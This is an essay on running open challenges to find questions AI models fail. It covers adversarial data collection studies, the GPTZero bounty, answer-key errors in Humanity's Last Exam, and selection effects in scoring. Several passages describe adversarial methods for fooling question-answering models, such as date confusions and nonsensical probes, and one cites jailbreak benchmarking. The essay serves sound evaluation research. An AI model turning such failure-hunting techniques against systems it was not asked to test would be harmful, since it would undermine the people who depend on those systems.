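Entrants can also use AI to write the questions. In the Manifold contest, one person spent several rounds with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro designing a drawing task that was hard for the model. It asked for a sad clown facing a mirror in which the clown grins, with two and a half of its four balloons visible and a line of text with its letters in reverse order but not mirrored. The organiser rejected it partly because a person would need only ten minutes for it. The organiser also remarked that it looked like the work of an LLM, and then ruled that such puzzles didn't meet the requirement to be easy to produce.

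Most open challenges should allow AI-written questions, because a counterexample is valid no matter who or what thought of it. A failure to find one is also stronger evidence when entrants search with AI, because they can try many more ideas. The curl project benefited from an AI-assisted search in 2025, before it ended its bounty. Joshua Rogers, a researcher, used AI tools to examine the program and sent in a list of possible faults that led to dozens of fixes.

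However, checking candidates then costs more than finding them. Suppose an entrant's program writes 10,000 questions and asks a model each one once, at a cent per attempt, and the model gets 1% of them wrong. The entrant has spent $100 to find 100 candidates. If the organisers then pay 30 people $1.25 each to try every candidate, which is five minutes' work at $15 an hour, they spend $3,750. Many of the 100 will be occasional slips or have a wrong answer key. The organisers could save most of the money by first requiring that the model fail a question repeatedly, and by testing only one question of each kind.

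AI may also reduce the variety that makes a crowd useful. If 100 people ask the same model for ideas, they will probably get many of the same ones, so they may search less widely than 20 people who rely on their own experience. Organisers could ask entrants which tools they used, and offer a separate prize for questions that come from the entrant's own work or daily life.

### When the organiser makes one of the models

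DeepMind's contest covers models from Google and its competitors. Google's results on the exam don't suggest that it favoured its own models. As Rojas points out, OpenAI's models came first and second, and the best Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, came third. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth. DeepMind chose the original questions using five models, two of them Google's, which if anything made the exam harder for Google.

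But a company in this position has advantages that outsiders can't easily check. DeepMind has the answers to the exam's private questions, which its competitors lack. A company that runs a contest also sees the public's best entries first, and could use them to improve its model before competitors know about them. To avoid this, it could have an outside group receive the entries and send the accepted ones to every company on the same day.

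The company's motive also matters. Software makers pay for bug reports so they can fix flaws before attackers use them, and an AI company that wants a better model or a harder exam has a similar reason to welcome failures. A company that hopes to announce that nobody could find a task its model fails has a reason to discourage them. It could choose a small prize, a short deadline and strict judges, each of which would look reasonable by itself. To make such an announcement credible, the company should let outsiders set the terms, and it should publish every rejected entry with the reason.

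## Record how much searching each failure took

A list of failures doesn't show how common failure is unless readers also know how many attempts produced it. Suppose two contests, each about a different model, both publish 20 everyday questions that the model gets wrong. Entrants tried 40 questions in the first contest and 40,000 in the second, so the first model failed on half the questions and the second on one in 2,000. Both lists refute a claim that the model never fails, and they might look equally bad, but anyone choosing between the models would want to know how many questions were tried.

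### The GPTZero bounty

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, launched a bounty in late 2026 with version 5.0 of its detector. It offers $1,000 to the first person who finds a human-written text of at least 750 words, from 2020 or earlier, that the detector rates as 75% AI or more. It also pays $100 for each published example of at least 300 words that it accepts. The company says the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 50,000 essay-length texts.

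At an error rate of 1 in 50,000, someone who scans 500,000 human texts should expect about ten errors. They could claim the prize and post all ten online, and the company's figure could still be right. But if ten errors came from a random sample of 50,000 texts, where about one is expected, the figure would almost certainly be wrong. If it were right, fewer than one in a million such samples would contain ten or more errors.

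Under the bounty's rules, claimants must prove that a person wrote the text, but they don't have to report how many texts they scanned. The bounty can help the company find errors to fix, which is one of its stated aims, but it can't test the error rate. An unclaimed prize wouldn't confirm the rate either. If people scan 5,000 texts in all, they have a 90% chance of finding no errors if the stated rate is correct, and a 37% chance if the true rate is ten times as high.

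The error rate also depends on the kind of text. GPTZero's general description of its technology gives a higher rate, about 1 in 4,000 human texts, which would mean about 125 errors in 500,000 scans. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the lower one covers only essay-length texts and the detector works best on longer ones. A claimant should therefore record what they scanned as well as how much. Someone who picks old press releases because they sound like a chatbot will probably find errors faster than someone who picks texts at random.

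### How adversarial data collection works

People who hunt for bounties mostly work in private, so nobody counts their unsuccessful attempts. Adversarial data collection usually takes place inside a program that can count them. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used it to test models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short passage. Their procedure had five steps:

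1. A crowdworker receives a passage and one of the three answers.
2. The worker writes a statement for which that answer is right.
3. The model judges the statement, and the worker immediately sees the probability it gives to each answer.
4. If the model is right, the worker writes another statement, up to a limit of five in the first round of the experiment and ten in later rounds.
5. If the model is wrong, two other people label the statement without relying on the writer's word, and a third breaks any tie. The writer earns a bonus if they confirm the error.

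One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The statement is definitely correct, but the model answered "neither".

The immediate feedback lets a writer learn from each failed attempt, for example by noticing which wording made the model less confident.

### The validated model error rate

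*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes an online platform for collecting examples in this way, and defines the validated model error rate as the number of model errors that other people confirmed, divided by the total number of examples. If writers try 1,000 questions, the model appears to miss 120, and checkers confirm 70 of those, the rate is 7%.

An open challenge should copy this measure because it counts the questions that the model got right and leaves out the "failures" in which the entrant was wrong. Leaving those out can make a large difference. In the first round of the experiment by Nie and colleagues, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.68% of examples, but other people confirmed an error on only 18.33%. In the second round, against a better model, the figures were 16.59% and 8.07%. Confirmed errors fell by more than half, but unconfirmed ones fell only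 from about 11% of examples to 9%, so about half of the apparent failures in the second round were unconfirmed. Against a very strong model, most unchecked claims of failure could be mistakes by the people making them.

Writers with more expertise also produce questions that others reject or have to fix. Sung and colleagues gathered 399 questions for the AdvQA collection through a writing competition. An expert editor revised and filtered them, trivia teams then objected to some as ill-posed, and 182 remained.

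The validated model error rate differs from the rate at which a model fails in ordinary use, because the writers were looking for failures. It also varies with who the writers are, what they can see and how much they earn. Kiela and colleagues reported rates of 33.74% for answering questions about a passage and 43.90% for detecting hate speech, but warned that differences in the interfaces and models make the rates hard to compare across tasks.

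Even two error rates for the same task may be calculated differently. *Dynabench* gives 33.24% for language inference over four rounds. These apparently include the three rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, for which Nie and colleagues reported 9.52% overall. The fourth round added only about 1,000 of the 170,294 examples, too few to explain the difference, so the two papers must have counted errors or examples differently. Organisers should publish the numerator and denominator as well as the percentage.

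### When the model improves

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. Before the second and third, they replaced the model with a stronger one trained partly on the examples from earlier rounds. They used BERT and RoBERTa models, which were among the best language models of the time. The third round included news, fiction, court transcripts and other texts, so the table also gives its results for Wikipedia passages alone.

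| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, Wikipedia only | Round 3, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | RoBERTa | Stronger RoBERTa | Stronger RoBERTa |
| Tries allowed per passage | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Validated model error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 6.92% | 8.60% |
| Average tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per validated error | 3.3 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

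The overall rate rose slightly in the third round, probably because of the new kinds of text rather than a worse model, since the rate on Wikipedia passages fell.

The drop from 18% to 8% is harder to interpret, because the researchers also raised the pay and doubled the limit on tries from five to ten. Under the higher limit, a worker stuck on a difficult passage can make up to five more unsuccessful attempts before moving to another one, which lowers the error rate even if the model hasn't changed. The better model probably explains most of the drop, but the published figures don't separate its effect from that of the other changes.

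In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) kept more conditions the same. Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia passage and wrote questions that could be answered with a phrase from it. They earned $2 for a set of up to five questions that beat the model. The researchers ran the experiment with three models and recruited writers under the same rules each time. Writers beat the weakest model, BiDAF, 59.4% of the time, compared with 47.1% for BERT and 44.0% for RoBERTa.

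Those rates were calculated before validation. The researchers later gave some of the questions to three other people each and accepted a question if at least one of them gave the writer's answer. This left 88% of the questions written against BiDAF, 85% of those written against BERT and 83% of those written against RoBERTa. Multiplying the earlier rates by these percentages gives rough validated rates of 52%, 40% and 36%.

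On an ordinary benchmark of similar questions, RoBERTa made 62% fewer errors than BiDAF when only exact answers counted as correct, but writers fooled it only 26% less often. Anyone relying on the benchmark alone would have greatly overestimated how hard RoBERTa was to fool.

### One model, many questions

A single search against one model can't show a trend, but it can produce a useful record. For *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), Sheng, Singh and colleagues asked crowdworkers to fool the model that had won a 2020 competition for answering questions about photographs. One worker asked how many cartoon drawings were on a cat's tie. Each task ended when the worker fooled the model or had asked ten questions, and workers could skip a picture after three unsuccessful questions.

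The workers claimed to have fooled the model with 43.71% of their 75,669 questions, and other people confirmed 37.69%. Sheng and colleagues compared this with the 9.52% in *Adversarial NLI* and suggested that models are much easier to fool about pictures than about language inference. They may be right, and most of the errors found in DeepMind's exam also involved pictures. But the models, the writers' instructions and the tasks all differed, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much easier it is to fool models about pictures than about text.

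The paper also reports an average of 5.25 tries before a validated failure, but dividing 75,669 questions by 28,522 validated failures gives 2.7 questions per failure. The two averages evidently count attempts differently, and a reader who used one in place of the other would be off by a factor of about two. Organisers can avoid this confusion by defining an attempt before the contest starts, for example as one new question put to the model, whether or not the entrant later submits it to the contest.

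### Changing the model but not the writers

If fewer people fool a model in the second year of a contest, the model may have improved, or the entrants may be less skilled or less interested. The hate speech project on Dynabench faced this problem. Trained analysts tried to fool a model over four rounds. The researchers retrained the model after each round, and its error rate fell. They had no unchanged model for comparison, so the fall could partly reflect a change in what the analysts wrote.

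*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) included such a comparison. The researchers ran 20 rounds of language inference with two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group always faced the original model. For the other, the researchers retrained the model after every round on all the examples that group had written so far. Both groups wrote about the same ten paragraphs, produced 550 statements per round and earned a bonus for each confirmed success.

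The share of statements that fooled the original model stayed roughly constant, apart from ups and downs as different workers took part, while the share that fooled the retrained model fell. Boredom or a shortage of new ideas would have lowered both shares, so the retrained model had become harder to fool.

But it had improved mainly on those ten paragraphs, and it did about as well as the original model on two broader tests. A company that trains its model on every entry to a challenge could similarly make next year's entrants less successful, especially if they try the same topics, without making the model much better at anything else.

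Organisers who repeat a challenge could borrow this design by asking some randomly chosen entrants to search for failures in last year's model, if it is still available. If they find failures in the old model as often as last year's entrants did, but less often in the new one, the new model is probably better. If they find failures less often in both, this year's entrants are probably less skilled or less motivated.

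### How writers learn a model's weak points

The rate can also change a lot while the model stays the same. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to different ways of writing questions about a passage. When workers simply wrote questions, 0.63% of the questions were validated failures of a strong question-answering model. When workers could see the model's answers and earn a bonus for fooling it, 1.86% were, and the median time per validated failure fell from 3.2 hours to 81 minutes.

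In another condition, the researchers did not ask workers to fool the model, but gave them questions suggested by a second AI program, which they could use or edit. The researchers chose suggestions that a question-answering model tended to get wrong. The rate rose to 4.02%, more than six times the rate without suggestions, and the time per failure fell to 29 minutes. Organisers should record which tools the searchers used, since those can matter more than the bonus.

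Preparation probably matters even more. The DADC (2022) research workshop held a contest in which each team submitted 100 official questions, and the team with the highest validated model error rate won. The leading team, from the University of Texas at Austin, described its method in *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022). Before final validation, 62% of the team's questions had fooled the model. That is over 30 times the 1.86% that crowdworkers managed in *Models in the Loop*, although the crowdworkers may have faced a different model.

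The team began with a list of things that might confuse a model, such as negation, dates, arithmetic and sentences that mislead the reader until the last word. They tried each on a small sample of questions and measured how often it confused the model. They also asked nonsensical questions to see how the model guessed. Given a passage about Stephen Austin, who colonised Texas in the nineteenth century, and a question about the Golden Globes, the model answered that Austin had won Best Actor in 1997. It seemed to pick a name because the question asked "who", whether or not the passage contained the answer.

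The team then wrote questions for which this kind of guess would be wrong. In one passage, a country music show called the Opry moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked which venue hosted the show on June 13, 1935. A person can work out that it was still at the Hillsboro Theatre, but the model chose the Dixie Tabernacle, apparently because "June 13" appears next to that name in the passage.

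Only a few of the strategies consistently worked more than half the time, and the team concentrated on those in its official questions. It also skipped some passages that looked too simple and wrote several questions about promising ones. Kovatchev and colleagues report all this, but the 62% success rate leaves out both the trial questions and the skipped passages. If the team had made 300 trial attempts and succeeded in 90, its success rate over all 400 attempts would have been 38%.

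Picking a winner by validated model error rate rewards teams for practising where nobody counts their attempts and submitting only what works, as the Texas team's 62% shows. The organisers of an open challenge should pay for valid failures and use the rate only to describe the search, so that entrants have less reason to hide unsuccessful attempts.

The number of people searching matters as well, because ten people working for ten minutes put in 100 minutes of effort in total, not ten. The Texas team spent five to ten minutes on each passage, sometimes with about ten members present, and thought larger groups did better. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), from another team in the contest, compared annotator groups of different sizes on successful attacks, cost and confidence.

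### Searches against current models

Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so none of these rates describes the systems that people use now. Published records of people's unsuccessful attempts to make current models fail seem to be scarce, but some automated searches do record them. In *AdversaBench* (2026), a program repeatedly altered tasks until a panel of judges agreed that an AI model had failed.

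The program kept altering tasks until every one led to a failure, so a list of failures would show the same 100% for following instructions, reasoning and using tools, even though instruction tasks took more searching. They needed an average of 2.4 rounds of alteration, compared with 1.1 for the other two kinds. Only four of the ten original instruction tasks produced a failure on the first attempt, compared with nine out of ten in each of the other categories. These counts don't show how long a person would take to find the same failures.

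Because a chatbot's answers vary, an entrant can also ask one question 100 times and submit the worst answer. A log should therefore count different questions separately from repeated attempts at the same one.

### A log to publish

In most contests, entrants try out questions in their own chat windows, and the organisers see only the questions the model failed. Organisers could instead provide a web page that passes each question to the model and stores the answer, and accept only failures first found there. Some people would still try out questions elsewhere first. To get a more complete record, organisers could also pay a small group to do all their searching on the page, and report that group's results separately.

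*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which deals with attempts to get around models' safety rules, recommends keeping every prompt and answer in order, including failed calls and retries, along with the rule for when to stop. The published summary can be much shorter. For a small contest about everyday written questions, it might look like this:

| What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|
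| Model | One fixed version, high reasoning effort, no tools |
| People who searched | 60, of whom 54 found no valid failure |
| Time spent searching | 150 hours, added up over all 60 people |
| Pay and prizes | $15 an hour, plus $100 for each valid failure |
| Help from AI | 22 people used a chatbot to suggest questions |
| Different questions tried | 2,400, including practice and abandoned ideas |
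| Times the model answered | 3,900, including repeats |
| Failures that searchers claimed | 72 |
| Failures that other people confirmed | 36 |
| Validated model error rate | 36 out of 2,400, or 1.5% |
| Search time per confirmed failure | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Reason for stopping | A closing date announced in advance |

With this log, a reader can see that 2,364 of the 2,400 questions didn't lead to a confirmed failure, and that half of the claimed failures were mistaken. The organisers should also publish each person's results, without names. For example, one person might have found 30 of the 36 failures in 400 attempts, a rate of 7.5%, while the other 59 people found six in 2,000 attempts, a rate of 0.3%. The overall rate of 1.5% would be far from both, and organisers planning another contest would benefit from asking the most successful person how they found so many failures.

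## Check the answers to submitted tasks

A model can appear to fail a task because the person who submitted it got the answer wrong. Suppose someone submits the OPEN ALL NIGHT question with the answer green, blue, red. Every model that correctly answers green, red, red will seem to fail. A contest that keeps only the tasks a model fails will keep nearly all the tasks with wrong answer keys but drop most of the sound ones, because the model solves them.

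Suppose people submit 1,000 tasks and 20 of them, or 2%, have a wrong key. If the model fails 5% of the other 980, the organisers keep 49 sound tasks and the 20 with wrong keys, so about 29% of the kept tasks are wrong. A better model that fails only 1% of the sound tasks leaves about ten of them alongside the same 20 bad ones, and 67% of the kept tasks are wrong. In general, if *e* is the share of submissions with a wrong key and *f* is the share of sound tasks that the model fails, the share of kept tasks with a wrong key is

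e / (e + (1 − e)f).

The last column of the table shows what remains if the organisers check every kept task and catch 90% of the wrong keys.

| Sound tasks the model fails | Kept tasks with a wrong key | After a check that catches 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 29% | 4% |
| 1% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 67% |

A check that is good enough for one model may therefore be too weak for its successor. To keep tasks with wrong answer keys below 5% of the final collection, organisers have to catch 87% of them if the model fails 5% of sound tasks, and 97% if it fails 1%. The five best models on DeepMind's exam got 2% to 4% of the questions wrong on a single try, so a contest for everyday questions already needs very careful checking.

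The formula assumes that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. It sometimes will, for instance when the submitter makes a common mistake. If the model's answers matched half of the 20 wrong keys, the 29% would fall to 17%.

Grading mistakes build up in the same way. If a program that compares answers with the key rejects 1% of correct answers, and the model answers 1% of tasks incorrectly, about half of the recorded failures will be grading mistakes.

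### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, although it sought expert-level questions rather than easy ones. Phan and colleagues called for submissions in September 2024. The best 50 questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each, for a total of $500,000. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of their paper that Nature published, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) describe how they chose the questions.

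A contributor entered a question, its answer and a detailed solution, and the organisers' system put the question to several leading models, which Scale AI says included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed it. A multiple-choice question went forward if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers encouraged contributors to change a question when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, for example by adding answer choices. This removes lucky guesses, but a contributor who keeps changing a question until the models fail may stop at a change that makes the contributor's own answer wrong.

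The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions beat the models. If 2% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those beat the models, 1,400 of the 13,000 questions, or 11%, would be bad. This estimate is rough because a contributor who reworded a question several times made several attempts. But it shows that reviewers could have had many mistakes to find even if contributors were right 98% of the time.

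Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each question one to three times and worked with the contributors to improve the questions. In a second round, the organisers and expert reviewers approved the best ones. They narrowed 13,000 submissions to 6,000 candidates, and the first public release had 3,000 questions. The final public set has 2,500, and the organisers also keep a private set.

According to Phan and colleagues, reviewers didn't have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In that time an expert can usually tell whether a question is clear and belongs to the right field, but can rarely repeat a long derivation or find an obscure source. The rule saved reviewers a great deal of time, but it made the check weakest for the hardest questions, which the organisers wanted most.

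### The chemistry and biology audit

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, tested one on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 and found some of the official answers puzzling. It then had human experts and AI tools check the answers to the text-only questions against published research. About 29% of those answers directly conflicted with the literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse blamed the exam's incentives, because contributors had to show that models failed the questions but reviewers didn't have to show that the official answers were correct.

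One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gave oganesson, of which people have only ever made a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that chemists expect oganesson to be a solid, that some doubt it would behave like a noble gas, and that published estimates of the Earth's gases don't include it. The contributor evidently intended a trick question, but its answer depends on choices that another expert could reasonably reject.

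Another question asked how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour, and the contributor's explanation cited the relevant American standard. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the same standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applied to vials. By their reading, a pharmacist should use an ampule immediately, but a model that gave this safer answer would have been marked wrong.

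A third question was harder to settle. Its key stated that adult snakeflies, a kind of predatory insect, feed on nectar. FutureHouse found no study that recorded this, only studies of related insects. But an obscure paper may report a single sighting. The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust this key without proving it wrong, and the 29% probably includes other questions like it.

The figure also doesn't represent the whole exam. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, compared with 11% for biology and medicine and 7% for chemistry, and a mathematician can often prove that an answer is right.

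### The organisers' estimate and reply

The organisers had run their own audits and offered rewards for reporting mistakes. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. After FutureHouse published its findings, the organisers commissioned another review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated disagreement at about 18%. They replied that this is in line with other benchmarks written by experts, and that doctors often disagree about complex health questions.

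They also objected to counting a question as flawed because a single expert dissents. Under that rule, their own figure for these subjects would rise from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. So the two sides mostly agree on how often experts object, but disagree on how many objections it takes to count a question as flawed.

The rule for counting a question as flawed matters because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 10% of answer keys are wrong, and each reviewer spots 80% of the wrong keys but also objects to 10% of the right ones. A single reviewer will object to 17% of the questions, which overstates the problem. If two reviewers work independently and a question counts as flawed only when both object, the figure falls to about 7%, below the true 10%.

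The comparison with other benchmarks is less convincing. It shows that the organisers did about as well as others, but a model still loses a point for each wrong key. The guidelines for the exam also required an unambiguous answer that specialists in the field accept. A question that well-informed specialists keep disagreeing about doesn't meet that requirement, even if its key is right.

The organisers responded to the criticism by announcing HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they would keep revising as people reported problems. FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks.

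### Checking all 2,500 questions

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole public exam. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to show where they strongly disagreed with the answer key. Alibaba's experts then decided whether to accept each question unchanged.

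If a question had a fault that seemed repairable, two teams of experts each proposed a correction that preserved what the question was meant to test. Alibaba's experts then chose or combined the proposals. This process covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where other people can reproduce an answer.

Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged, the researchers repaired 1,143, and 689 were left as uncertain. The share that didn't pass unchanged is far higher than the 15.4% disagreement rate, but a question could fail for reasons that don't affect anyone's score. Of the 19 kinds of fault the researchers listed, ten concern the explanation, five the question and only four the answer. Some questions may also have been left as uncertain because the team lacked the right specialist.

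When Zhai and colleagues tested eight leading models on the corrected exam, scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. They rose by 30 to 40 points on questions where the wording or the answer key had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up roughly a quarter of the questions tested.

The gains may be somewhat overstated, because models also suggested some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but an expert who sees a plausible answer from a model may lean towards it, and models will then score better. Organisers who use models to help correct an answer key should test at least one model that was not used to correct it.

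The latest revision is HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its index of model intelligence, and in the same update corrected ambiguous and mistaken questions in a knowledge test of its own. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, half of HLE-Diamond tests reasoning and half tests knowledge. Each model answers every question once, without tools, and another model checks the answers against the key. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, with a margin of error of about three points due to the number of questions alone.

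### Scores and the highest honest score

Scores on the original exam rose quickly after its release.

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | 74.2% |

The score for Gemini 3 Pro comes from the live leaderboard for the exam by Phan and colleagues, and Anthropic reported the score for its own Claude Fable 5.2. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because tools such as web search can help with questions about obscure facts, and developers of the later models could have seen the public questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after the exam separately for the second reason. Even so, neither difference seems likely to explain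 most of the rise from 8% to 74%.

Wrong answer keys limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong, a model could score at most 84.6% unless it repeated some of the contributors' mistakes. Nobody knows the true share of wrong keys, since an expert who disagrees with a key may be mistaken, so the next table uses several possible values.

| Share of keys that are wrong | Highest honest score | Sound questions answered correctly by a model that scores 74.2% |
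|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 78% |
| 15.4% | 84.6% | 88% |
| 18% | 82% | 90% |
| 25% | 75% | 99% |

Claude Fable 5.2 still fails either more than a fifth of the sound questions or hardly any, depending on the row. Checking the questions it got wrong would show more about what it can't do than waiting for a higher score.

These errors mattered much less when the exam was new. In early 2025, o1 lost 92 of 100 points, and if 15.4% of the answer keys were wrong, they could account for about a sixth of that loss. Claude Fable 5.2 lost 25.8 points, and the same wrong keys could account for 60% of that loss. As models learn to solve the questions with correct keys, the remaining failures can become less trustworthy because a larger share of them may come from wrong keys.

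A high score also limits how many answers in the key can be wrong. If a model scores 74.2% and never matches a wrong answer in the key, at most 25.8% of the key is wrong. Zhai and colleagues repaired 1,143 questions, or 46% of the exam, so many of those questions must already have had correct answers. This limit doesn't hold if the model has seen the key, since it can then repeat the key's mistakes. A score higher than correct answers alone could earn is a sign that the model has seen the key or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions.

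### A procedure for an open challenge

Answers are easier to check in an open challenge than in Humanity's Last Exam, because ordinary people can check everyday questions. Organisers also have far fewer answers to check if they only check tasks the model has failed.

However, requiring the model to fail repeatedly doesn't filter out tasks with wrong keys. A model that reliably gives the right answer will be marked wrong on every attempt if the key is wrong, whereas many real failures happen only some of the time. Suppose that in the first example, the model fails only 10 of the 49 sound tasks on every attempt. If the organisers keep only consistent failures, they will keep those 10 along with 20 tasks that have wrong keys. When a model gives the same "wrong" answer every time, the key needs an especially careful check.

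The check should start with people who haven't seen the key or the model's answer solving the task independently and writing down their answers. The people who supply the human baseline can do this too. If 38 of 40 adults arrive at the submitter's answer to the sign question, the key is almost certainly right, because people who misread such a question would seldom all misread it the same way. DeepMind's rule that three of four raters must answer correctly gives some of the same protection.

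But people sometimes make the same mistake. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. If the submitter made this mistake, many solvers would confirm the wrong answer, and a model that answered 5 cents would appear to have failed a question that most people can answer.

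Organisers should therefore require a reasoned solution from every submitter and have a reviewer check each step. The reviewer should solve the task before reading the solution, since it is easy to accept an argument when you already know its conclusion. If the answer depends on a fact, the reviewer should read the relevant passage in the source. The explanation submitted with the ampule question cited the right document, and a reviewer who only confirmed that the document existed would have accepted the question.

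Somebody should also try to defend a different answer. If the submitter of the sign question had forgotten to say that spaces don't count in the colour sequence, a reader could reasonably count them and answer green, blue, green. A reader who restarted the sequence with each word would answer green, green, green. A submitter who has one reading in mind may not notice the others. Zhai and colleagues also looked for false premises, missing conditions, claims that later theory had overturned, and notation errors that change the meaning.

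Human checkers should settle on an answer before they read the model's reasons, because a fluent explanation can persuade people to give up a correct answer. The reasons are still worth reading afterwards. If they include counting each space as a letter, the task's wording may be at fault. If they include the claim that the third letter of ALL is blue, the model has made a mistake.

Two other signs can show which keys to check first. If several models from different companies agree on an answer that isn't in the key, the key may well be wrong. Their agreement isn't proof, because models can share a weakness, such as misreading the same picture. Zhai and colleagues also found a strong association between a model's confidence and errors in the question or the key. Confidence would have been a much less useful sign when the exam came out, because models then were often very confident and wrong.

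If the checkers correct a task, the organisers should treat it as new and test both people and the model on it again. The model's failure will often disappear, judging by the gains of 30 to 40 points on faulty questions. If the checkers can't agree on the answer, the task shouldn't count as a counterexample, but the organisers can publish it with a note on what kind of expert might settle it.

Checkers can also reject a sound task by mistake, and these mistakes matter more as models improve. If a model fails 1% of sound tasks, 1,000 submissions would yield only about ten real counterexamples, and three wrong rejections would remove almost a third of them. Submitters should be able to read and answer objections before the organisers decide. A contributor with the right paper could have settled the snakefly case in a few minutes.

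## Correct for selection before reporting a score

Even if every answer key is right, a score on the collected tasks is misleading. The organisers kept each task because a model failed it, so their selection partly explains a low score. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect. It arises when people choose items for a reason connected with the result they are measuring. In an open challenge, it can come from luck, from the choice of model used to screen the tasks, and from what people think of submitting.

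### Failures that happened by chance

Suppose a model has a 98% chance of answering each of 950 easy questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of 50 hard ones. In one run through all 1,000, it will miss about 19 easy questions and 45 hard ones, so organisers who keep only the failures will end up with about 64 questions.

They run the same model again on those 64. It gets nearly all of the 19 easy questions right, along with four or five of the hard ones, for a total of about 23, or 36%. The model hasn't changed, and its expected accuracy on the whole pool is 93.6% on both runs. But someone who compared its two scores on the collection, 0% and 36%, might think it had improved a great deal.

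This is regression to the mean. Items that people pick for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one the next time, because luck contributed to the first result and doesn't carry over. If *p* is the chance that the model solves a given question, the share of first-run failures that it should solve on a second run is

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p),

where both sums run over the whole pool. The share is zero only if the model always solves or always fails each question. If it instead had the same 93.6% chance on every question, it would solve 93.6% of its own failures on the next run. The accuracy on the pool therefore doesn't reveal how many of the failures will last, and organisers have to run the model again to find out.

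Organizers can correct for selection by choosing the questions on one set of runs and scoring the model on new ones. Requiring several failures in a row also removes most of the questions the model missed by chance, but the score on the runs used for choosing is still wrong, as the table shows for the same pool.

| Failures in a row needed to keep a question | Questions kept | Score on the runs used for choosing | Score on new runs |
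|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0% | 36% |
| 2 | 41 | 0% | 11% |
| 3 | 36 | 0% | 10% |

Looser rules admit more questions that models missed only by chance. A single miss in 20 attempts qualified a question for DeepMind's exam, so a question that all five models had a 98% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would still have qualified about one time in three. This doesn't lower the scores that DeepMind published, because those come from separate runs.

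Current models still miss many questions on one run that they answer correctly on another. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) put 161 questions about scientific images to each model three times. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 correctly on all three runs, which leaves 58 that it missed at least once. Many models solved a similar number of questions at least once, and the top scorers differed mainly in solving them every time. Failures collected from a single run would therefore include a good number of questions that the model can answer.

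### ZeroBench

ZeroBench, a 2025 set of 100 questions about pictures, is an extreme case of selection. Inspect Evals' *ZeroBench*, a page in a public collection of ready-to-run AI tests, describes how it was built. Twenty people wrote 140 candidate questions, each of which had to include something hard to see and require several steps of reasoning. One shows a shop's shelves and asks how much a customer would save with a loyalty card by buying every bottle of one brand on the top three shelves. Review and adversarial filtering, which removes questions that models can answer, cut the 140 candidates to 100. At that point, no commercial model could answer any of them.

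That score of zero is partly a result of the filter. Depending on how many of the 40 dropped questions a model had solved, its success rate on all 140 candidates could have been anywhere from 0% to 29%.

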